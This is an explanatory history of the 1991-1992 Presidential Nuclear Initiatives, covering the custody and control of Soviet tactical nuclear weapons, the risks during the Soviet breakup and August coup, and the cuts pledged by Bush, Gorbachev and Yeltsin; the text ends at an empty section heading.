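# The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives: withdrawing tactical nuclear weapons for fear of losing custody

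## What is a tactical nuclear weapon, and what does custody of one involve?

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) were parallel pledges by the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and then Russia to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. George H. W. Bush announced the American measures on 27 September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet measures on 5 October. On 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's pledges on behalf of Russia. The initiatives were not legally binding and included no inspections, but Sokov and Potter judge in their 2018 review, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, that the pledges brought deeper cuts than any treaty had achieved.

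Bush acted partly out of concern that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal amid the political upheaval, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. How serious that concern was depends on what the tactical weapons were, where they were kept, and what it takes to control one.

### Tactical and strategic weapons

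A tactical nuclear weapon is meant for use on the battlefield or in a fight at sea. American official documents often call it "nonstrategic". A strategic nuclear weapon, by contrast, has a long range and is aimed at the opponent's homeland. Examples are intercontinental missiles in silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and the bombs and cruise missiles of heavy bombers. *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf, 2010), a report for the US Congress, lists several kinds of tactical weapon: nuclear mines, artillery shells, missiles, and gravity bombs, which are dropped from aircraft. Navies also had nuclear torpedoes and depth charges, and the Soviet air defence troops had anti-aircraft missiles with nuclear warheads. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler, 1999) cites a Russian general who said that six types of Soviet gun, in calibres of 152, 203 and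 240 millimetres, could fire nuclear shells.

The line between tactical and strategic weapons is less clear than the examples suggest. A later edition of the congressional report, *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2013), explains that most analysts define tactical weapons by their shorter range, lower explosive power and battlefield targets. But a bomb's range depends on the aircraft that carries it. Negotiators avoided this problem by counting launchers. START I, the strategic arms treaty of July 1991, capped the number of intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and attributed an agreed number of warheads to each. It did not cover artillery shells or torpedoes, or require either side to declare how many it had.

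Short range also explains why so many of these weapons were kept close to a likely enemy. A gun has to be within a few dozen kilometres of its target, so an army that wants nuclear shells on the first day of a war must store them near the border beforehand. A ship that may meet a hostile submarine in mid-ocean must already have its nuclear torpedoes aboard. Keeping weapons near the expected battlefield, often abroad or at sea, is called forward deployment. At the end of the 1980s, as Woolf records, each side still had thousands of tactical weapons with its troops in the field, aboard naval vessels and on aircraft. The Arms Control Association counts nearly 5,000 American ones overseas by 1991, most of them assigned to NATO. Because the Soviet armed forces faced mainly west, their best airfields were outside Russia, as a Russian air force commander quoted by Handler later complained. Those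 airfields were in republics that would soon become foreign countries.

### Four kinds of control

"Control" over a nuclear weapon can mean possessing it, guarding it, having the authority to order its use, or being technically able to set it off. A single person or organization does not necessarily have all four kinds of control.

Custody of a nuclear weapon means both possessing and guarding it. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, defines custody as responsibility for controlling the "transfer, movement, and access" to a weapon or its components. Under the same rules, guards must keep unauthorised people out and, if that fails, do whatever is necessary to get the weapon back at once. No one may approach a weapon alone. At least two authorised people must be present, each cleared, familiar with the task and able to notice if the other does something wrong.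 Possession and guarding usually go together, but a state can divide them between organisations. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s, reported that troops of the KGB, the security service, guarded warhead depots run by the defence ministry's artillery directorate. Handler, who cites him, suggests that technical worries, command arrangements and perhaps politics lay behind such practices.

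Authority is the right to order a weapon's use. In practically every nuclear-armed state, it rests with a single head of state (Wellerstein 2020). Authority can pass to someone else without the weapon being moved. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior American commanders had standing permission to launch nuclear weapons under conditions set in advance. Feaver and Geers call this practice pre-delegation and trace its history in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*.

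Technical ability is what a person holding the weapon can do with it. Use control means the devices and procedures that stop such a person from detonating it without authorisation. The US Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes their purpose as to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A barrier that holds for only hours or days is useful mainly if guards are on their way.

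The best-known barrier is the permissive action link, a coded lock in or on the weapon that keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes these locks as supplements to the administrative controls; they do not replace orders and guards. The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks. Electromechanical and later electronic ones followed from the early 1960s, when the United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that the operators must enter two different codes almost simultaneously, so that no one can arm a weapon alone. Feaver and Geers write that such systems "separate possession from usability", so a thief who took a weapon would not immediately have a working bomb.

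Some weapons also have sensors that keep the arming circuit open until the weapon has undergone the motions of a real launch or drop. Some American weapons have a system that wrecks their critical components when it detects tampering, though the Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has one.

In the Soviet Union, the 12th Main Directorate of the defence ministry, or 12th GUMO, was responsible for custody of nuclear weapons. It grew out of a department that the ministry set up in September 1947 to study American nuclear weapons and their effects, and it became a main directorate shortly after the first Soviet test in 1949. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* describes it as effectively invisible to the public in Soviet times. Its officers collected each new warhead from the factory, moved and serviced it, inspected nuclear sites, and set the security standards that the armed services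 had to meet. They also ran the national-level stores, which probably numbered 29.

According to Handler, the front-line depots and many of the regional ones belonged to the armed services, not the 12th GUMO. Each service had its own "6th Directorate" to oversee safety, security and record-keeping, and mobile units to carry warheads from the depot to the troops who would fire them. The 12th GUMO began to take over the services' weapons only in 1998, so a nuclear shell near the front in 1991 was subject to its rules but in the army's possession. The head of the CIA later estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had more than 500 nuclear storage sites in 1990.

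### Always and never

All these arrangements involve what the American political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without a proper order. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control these weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones, and they describe the American system as an ongoing set of compromises among the three.

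Pre-delegation brings the "always" and "never" demands into conflict. It lets a commander act when an attack has killed the president or cut the lines to Washington, so the commander must already hold everything needed for a valid launch order, including any codes. He can therefore give an order that looks genuine to everybody below him, even if the conditions for it have not been met. This makes it more likely that the weapons can be used when needed, but preventing unauthorized use then depends on the integrity of a few officers.

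Dispersing the weapons makes both sides of the dilemma worse. An invading army would reach weapons near the border first, so the commanders holding them may feel that they must "use them or lose them", and it becomes more tempting to give authority and codes to lower ranks. Each additional depot also needs its own guards, keys, records and convoys. Handler argues that a few large stores may be easier to protect and keep count of than many small, scattered ones.

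Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each depot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a weapon in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* depots, the chance of at least one loss in the year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for 100 depots and 39 per cent for 500. Whatever the true risk per depot, the chance of a loss rises with the number of depots. In a state that is falling apart, the risks would not be independent, because garrisons that have lost their pay or their government tend to become unreliable at the same time. Losses would be more likely to come in clusters.

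The difference is easier to see by comparing two Soviet weapons in 1991, a nuclear artillery shell in a field depot and an intercontinental missile in a silo.

An armed service possesses both weapons, but they are very different objects. The missile's warhead sits on top of the missile in a fixed silo with a heavy lid, and guards protect it there unless it is launched in a nuclear war. Soldiers can lift the shell onto a truck, and the guards at its depot protect a stock that is meant to be moved. In a crisis, mobile units would drive the shells out towards the guns, and their vehicles would then serve as the depot.

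Authority over the two weapons hardly differed, since the right to order the use of either lay in Moscow. As early as 1965, American intelligence analysts assumed that Soviet army depots would release warheads only on orders from the defence ministry.

Outsiders were least sure about technical ability. *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union, are Moscow's Nukes Safe?*, a note the Association of the US Army (AUSA) produced before the Soviet Union dissolved, presumed that most strategic warheads had safeguards that would make them useless to dissidents or terrorists, but it was much less confident about tactical ones. In December 1991 American officials worried most about older tactical weapons with few coded locks or perhaps none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fears Arms Race Among Soviet States*. In the same article, Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association pointed to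 a different barrier. An artillery warhead probably could not arm itself until the gun barrel had set it spinning, and the army stored shells and guns separately, so a thief would have needed both.

If the suspicion about the locks was right, preventing unauthorized use depended far more on custody for the shell than for the missile. Someone who overran a silo would still have needed the codes, while a thief with a shell would have had to work out how to detonate it or find a gun to fire it, and nobody in Moscow could have stopped them by refusing permission.

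### How many there were in 1991

The American stockpile stood at 21,392 warheads of all kinds in 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. Soviet figures are much less exact. Press reports in December 1991 gave a total of more than 27,000, about 10,000 strategic and 17,000 tactical. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, also used 27,000. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister for atomic energy, called that "the lowest estimate" and thought it was accurate to within 15 or 20 per cent, which allows for a total of about 32,000. The CIA's official estimate in May 1992 was 30,000, give or take 5,000. The agency also believed that 6,000 to 9,000 of the weapons had been outside Russia in the autumn of 1991, about 3,000 of them strategic.

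Estimates for tactical weapons alone range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. Handler compares two of them, one from Alexei Arbatov, a deputy chairman of the defence committee in the Russian parliament, and the other from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals.

| Soviet tactical warheads, 1991 | Arbatov | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces (missiles, shells, mines) | 6,700 | 4,800 |
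| Air defence | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Air force | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Navy | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| Total | 21,700 | 15,000 |

Air force weapons account for nearly half of the gap. Arbatov also counted 700 nuclear mines, for which the NRDC gave no number. Sokov and Potter cite an "authoritative, but unofficial" estimate of almost 22,000, which is probably Arbatov's total rounded up. Handler thinks that total looks like the product of independent sources, but Arbatov may instead have started from the 32,000 total in the press and subtracted the strategic warheads that Moscow had declared under START. If so, his tactical figure would not be independent evidence for the 32,000 total.

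By any of these counts, tactical weapons made up more than half of the Soviet arsenal. The CIA said in early 1993 that it had a good understanding of where the weapons were but no complete account of them. Foreign governments could not estimate the total to within several thousand, so they could not have told from their own figures if a few had gone missing.

### From the Berlin Wall to December 1991

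- 9 November 1989: East Germany opens the Berlin Wall.
- 11 March 1990: Lithuania becomes the first Soviet republic to declare independence.
- 3 October 1990: East and West Germany unite.
- 1 July 1991: The remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolve it.
- 31 July 1991: Bush and Gorbachev sign START I.
- 19–21 August 1991: Hardliners attempt a coup against Gorbachev and fail, leaving Western experts to ask who had held the launch codes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported.
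- 27 September 1991: Bush announces the American initiative.
- 5 October 1991: Gorbachev replies with Soviet measures.
- 1 December 1991: Ukrainians vote for independence.
- 8 December 1991: The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare that the Soviet Union no longer exists.
- 21 December 1991: At Alma-Ata, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promise to return all tactical nuclear weapons on their soil to Russia by 1 July 1992.
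- 25 December 1991: Gorbachev resigns, and Russia takes over the Soviet Union's nuclear complex and its arms control commitments.

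## How secure were Soviet tactical weapons as the union broke up?

By September 1991 every Soviet republic had declared that its own laws took precedence over those of the union. Six had declared themselves nuclear-free, and Russia, Armenia and Georgia had laid claim to Soviet military installations. The US National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (1991), a secret memorandum based on information up to 16 September, listed these steps. Resistance to the Soviet army was especially strong in the Baltic and the Caucasus. Baltic activists called the troops there an occupying army. In Georgia, compliance with the draft fell from 94 per cent in the spring of 1989 to 11 per cent in the autumn of 1990. The Soviet armed forces had kept nuclear weapons in both regions until about that time.

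### Where the weapons were

Strategic weapons were in only four republics: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All 28 of the national warhead stores that the American analysts counted were in the same four. The armed services had spread their tactical weapons much more widely. In December 1991 the Los Angeles Times, using data from the Arms Control Association, reported that more than 2,000 of the 17,000 tactical weapons (about 12 per cent) had been outside the four republics before the upheavals of the past year. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Soviet nuclear command, wrote in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R.* (1992) that observers believed about ten republics had nuclear weapons on their soil.

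The National Security Archive (2021), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, gives a higher number, stating that tactical weapons were in 14 of the 15 republics. It adds that the Americans did not know this at the time, which is too strong. In their September memorandum, the intelligence analysts mentioned removals of warheads from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and the three Baltic states. Adding the four republics that had strategic weapons makes ten, which matches Blair's figure. The Los Angeles Times article also mentioned about 370 weapons in Central Asia. If all four Central Asian republics besides Kazakhstan had some of these, the total rises to 14 and leaves out only Moldova.

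American officials therefore knew in September about most of the places, and by December a careful newspaper reader could have worked out nearly all of them. It is less clear whether officials knew about the Central Asian weapons in September. The analysts named no Central Asian republic when they discussed removals, but the government has declassified only part of their memorandum.

### Removals before September 1991

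Many of the weapons in the most restive republics were gone before Bush spoke on 27 September. The American analysts wrote that Soviet military leaders had grown increasingly worried about internal threats since the late 1980s. They judged that the General Staff, the military's central command, had responded by removing "some warheads" from the Caucasus and the Baltic states, but they gave no number.

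Nikolai Sokov, who worked in the Soviet Foreign Ministry at the time, gives a fuller account in *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability* (2013). He describes a secret withdrawal of tactical warheads from almost all the republics outside the core four. It began after violence in Azerbaijan in January 1990 and continued through that year, probably into early 1991. Most of the warheads went to central stores, which had more guards and stronger fortifications than the depots attached to military units.

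The haste caused problems with both records and storage. Serving and retired officers later said in interviews that the bookkeeping had often been substandard. Planners often chose a destination simply because it was close or had spare room, and some stores ended up with more warheads than permitted. The removals reduced the risk that a crowd or militia would overrun a depot, but they also made a missing warhead harder to notice.

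Sokov wrote in 2013 that the withdrawal was complete by the autumn of 1991, but in 2018 he and Potter wrote that it was still unfinished when Bush made his announcement. The Central Asian weapons are the most likely explanation for the discrepancy. By December 1991 Moscow had announced that the Baltic and the Caucasus were clear, but the Los Angeles Times could report only that the Central Asian weapons had "apparently" moved. A senior State Department official told the newspaper that evidence of complete removal was growing but that Washington was not yet certain.

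On either version, tactical weapons had probably been withdrawn from most of the republics before the exchange of pledges that autumn. The National Security Archive therefore goes too far when it suggests that, without the pledges, hundreds or thousands of warheads would still have been in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union ended. The larger problem was in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The CIA's later figures imply that 3,000 to 6,000 tactical weapons were still outside Russia in the autumn of 1991.

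### Did Azerbaijani nationalists try to seize nuclear weapons?

Sokov links the start of the withdrawal to events in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990. The Azerbaijani Popular Front was a loose nationalist movement, and many of its members wanted independence. Dmitri Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, said it had mobilised 40,000 armed men and planned to take power on the day Soviet troops moved in. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported his claims and more than 100 deaths in the republic. Yazov was justifying the use of the army, so his account should be read with some caution.

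Sokov collected reports of three incidents in which nationalists may have tried to seize nuclear weapons:

- **An air defence unit near Baku.** The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote in 2004 that nationalists had attacked a mobile unit that looked after nuclear weapons and had captured its commander. After an exchange of fire they failed to take the site, because the unit had dug trenches beforehand. Sokov found no independent confirmation.
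- **A military airfield near Baku.** At least three Tu-22M3 bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons to Russia when a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway. The crews then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were approaching. The lead captain had a bomber's cannon fired into the concrete, moving the line of fire towards the crowd until it scattered, and the aircraft took off.
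- **A naval base at Zuh.** Leslie and Andrew Cockburn wrote in a 1997 book that attackers fought for 24 hours to reach nuclear torpedoes there and failed. Sokov doubts that the navy had nuclear torpedoes on the Caspian Sea at all, since it faced no major enemy fleet there.

The airfield story has the best source. A participant told it in the summer of 1991, on condition of anonymity, and a second person from a different agency confirmed the outline that autumn. But the alleged attempt at seizure is an inference. The crews believed that armed men were coming for the weapons, but the witness did not disclose who had sent the warning, and in the story the men never arrived. People in Baku also had other reasons to block a Soviet military airfield that month. The Cockburns quote a nationalist leader, Nimet Panakhov, promising a rally that he would take control of Soviet nuclear weapons. If he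 made that promise, it shows that he wanted the weapons, but not that he had a plan to seize them.

Sokov and Potter present the attempt as fact in their 2018 review, but they cite Sokov's chapter, so the review adds no new evidence. In the chapter, he calls the information "very sketchy" but also counts the episode among the closest calls of the period. "Very sketchy" is the better description. The army probably flew nuclear weapons out of Azerbaijan in a hurry and under pressure, and the American memorandum supports the claim that they were removed. Whether the Popular Front tried to seize any of them remains unproven.

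### Who controlled the weapons during the August coup?

On 18 August 1991 the leaders of the coup isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Foros, in Crimea. According to Sokov, they cut his communications at 4.32 in the afternoon, which also disconnected his Cheget, a portable console for authorising a nuclear launch. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had the other two consoles. Gorbachev's had priority, but if it went silent while the forces were on raised alert, the other two could take over its functions. This arrangement served the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, but in August 1991 it helped the plotters.

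Yazov, who had one of the other consoles, was a leader of the coup. It is less clear whether Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, supported it. The Los Angeles Times reported that he did, then printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Moiseyev later claimed that he alone had access to the launch system and never used it. Sokov does not believe him, because somebody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces on the morning of 19 August and probably needed the system to do so.

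Experts disagree on what the plotters could have ordered. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, told the Los Angeles Times that the chief of staff could launch strategic weapons by combining Gorbachev's codes with Yazov's. Blair writes that the commanders of the nuclear forces normally had to take part as well. According to Sokov, the plotters could have raised the alert and could have ordered retaliation if the warning system reported an American attack, but it is unclear whether they could have launched first. Many details of the system are still secret.

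These accounts mainly concern strategic weapons. For tactical weapons, the attitudes of the armed services and the custodians mattered at least as much. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, openly refused to follow the coup plotters, and the heads of the navy and the Strategic Rocket Forces did not support them. But Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and their nuclear missiles and shells, was one of the coup's leaders. Nothing is known about the position of the 12th GUMO, which had custody of the warheads.

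One account suggests that the 12th GUMO followed orders. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, recalled that its staff loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's Su-24M aircraft on the morning of 19 August. He could not remember this happening before. The crews received one envelope with arming codes and another with their target, and had to be ready to take off within an hour. About an hour later, commanders extended this to four hours.

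Sokov thinks this proves the plotters could bypass Shaposhnikov, but his source, a blog post written in 2011, twenty years after the coup, is too weak to prove it. If the story is true, though, it is the most alarming detail of those three days for tactical weapons, because an order from above ended in a single morning the normal Soviet practice of keeping bombs away from aircraft and codes away from crews.

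Yazov had Gorbachev's console brought to Moscow on the evening of 19 August, reportedly with its data erased. Gorbachev got it back only after he returned to Moscow on 21 August, about 73 hours after losing it.

On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev in Moscow whether he was sure he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. "Absolutely," Gorbachev answered, according to the National Security Archive's summary of the Soviet record. He also promised further measures to improve the system. Nunn was not reassured, and went on to work on what became the Nunn-Lugar programme of aid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

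Nunn had good reason for doubt. A president without a telephone or a working console could neither order the use of a weapon nor cancel somebody else's order. Gorbachev's answer is defensible only if "control" meant that the weapons had stayed with the Soviet armed forces and that nobody had fired one. Blair thought the coup had "compromised and degraded" the command system, but agreed that the system had still prevented unauthorised use. Later in September the leadership moved responsibility for its bodyguards from the KGB to a separate service, which made it harder for one official to isolate the president. As far as Sokov knows, the launch system stayed the same.

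### Reassurance and alarm

Two weeks after Nunn's visit, the American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet guards, locks and procedures were "generally well-suited to prevent the seizure or unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons. They also admitted major uncertainties about what might cause a breakdown. A nationwide civil war would put the effectiveness of the controls in doubt, and much would depend on whether the General Staff held together.

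Others were more confident. While the Soviet Union still existed, The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* put the chance of separatists capturing a nuclear weapon at "virtually zero" and dismissed the possibility of their using one. It accused Soviet officials of exploiting Western fears to get money. That accusation is a reason to discount some official warnings, but it does not explain why the General Staff secretly removed warheads from the Caucasus. Blair thought Soviet safeguards were stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. In 1992, Robert Norris, an analyst at the NRDC, saw little danger that 12 nuclear-armed states would soon replace one.

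Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, gave the best-known alarming figure in a television interview on 15 December 1991. He assumed that the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 weapons and would keep control of 99 per cent of them. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* quotes him as saying that this would leave "as many as 250" outside Moscow's control. The figure was an illustration, and Cheney offered no evidence there for the 99 per cent. But the task was demanding, since losing no more than one weapon out of 25,000 would have required a success rate of 99.996 per cent.

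The reassuring judgements are also less informative about tactical weapons than they first appear, because Western experts knew most about strategic weapons, which were the hardest to steal. The intelligence memorandum was mainly about strategic forces, and Blair relied partly on interviews with former officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He describes electronic blocking systems that gave the General Staff direct control over strategic weapons on alert, but for tactical warheads he points mainly to special custodians and separate storage.

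### Four dangers

"Loose nukes", the phrase that became common in 1991, covered several dangers with different causes. The evidence for them differs too.

**Unauthorised use by a unit.** A battery commander who wanted to fire a nuclear shell on his own initiative needed help from people outside his chain of command because, as Blair explains, one Soviet organisation managed the warheads and another commanded the troops. This separation was probably weaker near the border, where the armed services had their own depots. No unit is known to have tried to use a weapon without orders, and the crews at Khabarovsk, if the story is true, were obeying orders. Sagdeyev and other experts judged in August 1991 that tactical weapons were less likely to be used than strategic ones, because the warheads were usually not within easy reach of the launchers. The danger was probably low while the garrisons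 remained disciplined, but Blair warned that if discipline failed, the technical barriers would only delay unauthorised use.

The risk of theft or sale was greatest while weapons were moving. The intelligence analysts warned that large or unplanned movements by road and rail would expose warheads to seizure or sabotage, and that aggrieved ethnic groups might blockade the railways. Blair worried about insiders as well as attackers, since the army was packing and shipping thousands of small warheads. Poor records made both problems worse.

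In a 1992 case, Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear fuel plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by taking home 50 to 70 grams at a time. Each theft was small enough to pass as a normal production loss, and inflation had made his salary almost worthless. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him and some friends on an unrelated matter. His method would not have worked in a warhead depot, because warheads can't be removed a few grams at a time and had serial numbers and military guards, but someone working there could have had the same motive. There is good evidence of opportunity to steal warheads, but Sokov found no credible evidence that anyone succeeded.

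**Seizure by a republic.** A republic's government could try to take control of weapons without storming a depot, by persuading the guards to change their allegiance. In the autumn of 1991, Ukraine's new military staff studied whether the country could take over the nuclear weapons on its soil and use them to deter Russia. According to Sokov, the staff concluded that taking control was possible in principle but advised against becoming a nuclear power, partly because Ukraine lacked the industries needed to maintain the weapons. The strategic missiles were of little use against Russia because they could not hit anything closer than the Ural Mountains. Tactical weapons had a more suitable range, but the staff apparently did not consider them seriously.

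On 24 October the Ukrainian parliament confirmed that it wanted the country to become non-nuclear, but demanded control to ensure that the weapons were not used while they remained there. In November, experts at the Soviet Foreign Ministry doubted that Moscow could still withdraw weapons from the other republics without a political fight. Sokov concludes that the Soviet government had probably lost the power to decide where its weapons were kept, though it never tested this by ordering a withdrawal. In May 1992 the staff of two nuclear storage units at Ukrainian air bases swore allegiance to Ukraine, which gave Kyiv physical control of some weapons but not the codes to arm them. Seizure by a republic was therefore a more serious danger than a raid by nationalists, although the evidence that republics were interested in the weapons concerns strategic ones far more than tactical ones.

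The danger of a split in command has the strongest evidence because it happened, first in August 1991 and again after the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Gorbachev gave his console to Yeltsin, but Shaposhnikov and his chief of staff kept the other two. They now led the Joint Armed Forces of the Commonwealth, a temporary command for the forces that the new states had not yet divided. It answered to several heads of state at once, which in Sokov's view meant it answered to none. In January 1992 a conference of officers demanded that all the Commonwealth's leaders appear before it, but only Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan came. By March, officials who reported only to Yeltsin had all three consoles.

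During the coup, Wolfgang Panofsky, an American arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times that people usually worried about terrorists stealing a bomb or a "mad battery commander", but the coup had raised the possibility of losing control at the top. Locks and guards offer much less protection against that, because locks open for whoever has the codes and guards obey whoever has the authority. In December 1991, the officers at a depot in Ukraine could follow every rule for guarding their warheads and still not know which government would command them a month later.

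## What did Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin order in 1991 and 1992?

Bush was on holiday in Kennebunkport, Maine, when the coup failed, and he told his aides from there to begin work on a new disarmament proposal. On 5 September he put the request to his senior advisers at a National Security Council meeting, and 22 days later he announced the result on television. START, by contrast, had taken nearly a decade from proposal to signature (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, 2011).

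### Three weeks of drafting

Only a few people wrote the package, and they had earlier work to draw on. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assigned the first draft to a small group of officers on his Joint Staff. The Joint Staff had already studied tactical nuclear weapons at his request and had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive and gave constant trouble. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the Pentagon's civilian policy staff, above all its head, Paul Wolfowitz, had strongly opposed that recommendation. Cheney and the Army had also been against it. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. By September 1991 the main ideas were several years old but had lacked an order from the president.

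Cheney's civilian staff then reviewed the officers' draft. The Joint Chiefs had proposed eliminating all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, cruise missiles above all, but the civilians insisted on keeping a large share of the cruise missile warheads in storage, according to Sokov and Potter. Corin, however, writes that Bush's cuts went deeper than anything the Joint Chiefs or Scowcroft had advocated. The two accounts probably refer to different moments. Before the coup the Joint Staff had recommended giving up artillery shells, and in September its officers drafted a much broader proposal.

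The officials who normally prepared American arms control positions had almost no part in preparing this package. Sokov and Potter, drawing on a case study by Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, write that the State Department joined only at the last moment. Keeping the group small saved time and made a leak less likely. It also excluded the people with the most practice at writing definitions, counting rules and inspection procedures, none of which were in the finished package.

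### The day of the speech

Foreign governments learned of the package only hours before the public did. Letters from Bush reached selected heads of government and NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, as their offices opened on 27 September (Koch 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). Bush then telephoned François Mitterrand of France, John Major of Britain, Helmut Kohl of Germany, Gorbachev and Yeltsin, while Scowcroft called Wörner. Calling both Yeltsin and Gorbachev was a sensible precaution because it was no longer clear which of them would have to carry out a Soviet reply.

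Bush asked each leader for a reaction, but there was no time to change much. Mitterrand, Kohl and Yeltsin welcomed the proposals without qualification. Major raised two issues but apparently did not oppose the package. Bush began his calls to Major and Mitterrand by assuring them that the American decisions had nothing to do with British or French nuclear forces. Gorbachev was positive but somewhat cautious, though he agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

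Gorbachev responded eight days later, on 5 October. A delegation of American officials landed in Moscow at midday to explain the initiative and press for a good answer. Shortly afterwards the Soviet Foreign Ministry called in the delegation's leader and handed him the text of a speech that Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch writes that the response was faster, broader and more positive than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. As in Washington, a small group had prepared it, in this case from the defence and foreign ministries.

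### The four announcements

Bush made a second announcement in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin answered it the next day with a detailed list of his own. Yeltsin seems to have had more warning than Gorbachev, because Bush said in the address that he had already told Yeltsin about its main proposal.

The table shows what each leader promised to do with his country's weapons. "Stored" means withdrawn to central storage, a term that Washington and Moscow turned out to understand differently.

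| Weapon | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October | Bush, 28 January | Yeltsin, 29 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells | Destroyed | Destroyed | Untouched | Destroyed |
| Short-range missile warheads | Destroyed | Destroyed | Untouched | Destroyed |
| Nuclear mines | None left | Destroyed | None left | Destroyed |
| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Stored; a "portion" destroyed | No pledge | Half destroyed, half stored |
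| Naval weapons (ships, attack submarines, land-based naval aircraft) | Many destroyed, the rest stored | Stored; "some" destroyed | Untouched | One-third destroyed, two-thirds stored |
| Air force bombs and missiles | Untouched, but a planned missile cancelled | Untouched; storage offered if the US matched it | Untouched | Half destroyed; storage of the rest offered if the US matched it |
| Strategic weapons | Some off alert; new missiles cancelled | Some off alert; lower warhead limit | Production cut | Production cut |

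Koch supplies the American numbers that Bush left out. The United States was to withdraw about 1,000 artillery rounds and 700 warheads for the Lance, a short-range ballistic missile, from Europe. It would destroy these and another 400 artillery and Lance warheads already on its own territory, about 2,100 in all. The order applied worldwide, so it also covered any such weapons in South Korea, for which she gives no separate figure.

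The Navy had to remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, including 100 nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, and give up the bombs and depth charges assigned to its land-based aircraft. It sent about half of its tactical stockpile for destruction and stored the rest, including all the Tomahawks. Bush said that ships would not carry such weapons under "normal circumstances", which left him free to put them back in a crisis. The Army, by contrast, lost its nuclear weapons permanently.

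Gorbachev gave no numbers for tactical weapons, so outsiders had to estimate how many his promises covered. In a paper of November 1991, part of which the Center for History and New Media reproduces, the CIA wrote that almost 75 per cent of the Soviet tactical stockpile would be destroyed if he carried out his pledges. That figure is too high if it counts only weapons to be destroyed, unless "some" and "a portion" in his pledges meant nearly everything. Gorbachev promised to destroy completely only the weapons of the ground forces, which made up about a third of the total on the estimates by Arbatov and the NRDC. Adding all naval and air-defence weapons brings the share to 68 per cent on Arbatov's figures and 73 per cent on the NRDC's. The CIA's number therefore fits the total that Gorbachev promised either to destroy or to store.

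Yeltsin replaced the vague wording with fractions. Based on the same two estimates, his pledges would mean destroying about 62 per cent of the stockpile. That is close to the 64 per cent that the head of the 12th GUMO gave in 2007 when describing what the two leaders had promised.

Bush had called on the Soviet Union to eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, including air-defence warheads, but Gorbachev offered to store the air-defence warheads and destroy only some of them. Bush was asking for more than he gave in this area, because the United States had no comparable weapons to give up. The US Army had retired its own nuclear mines before 1991.

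### The strategic measures

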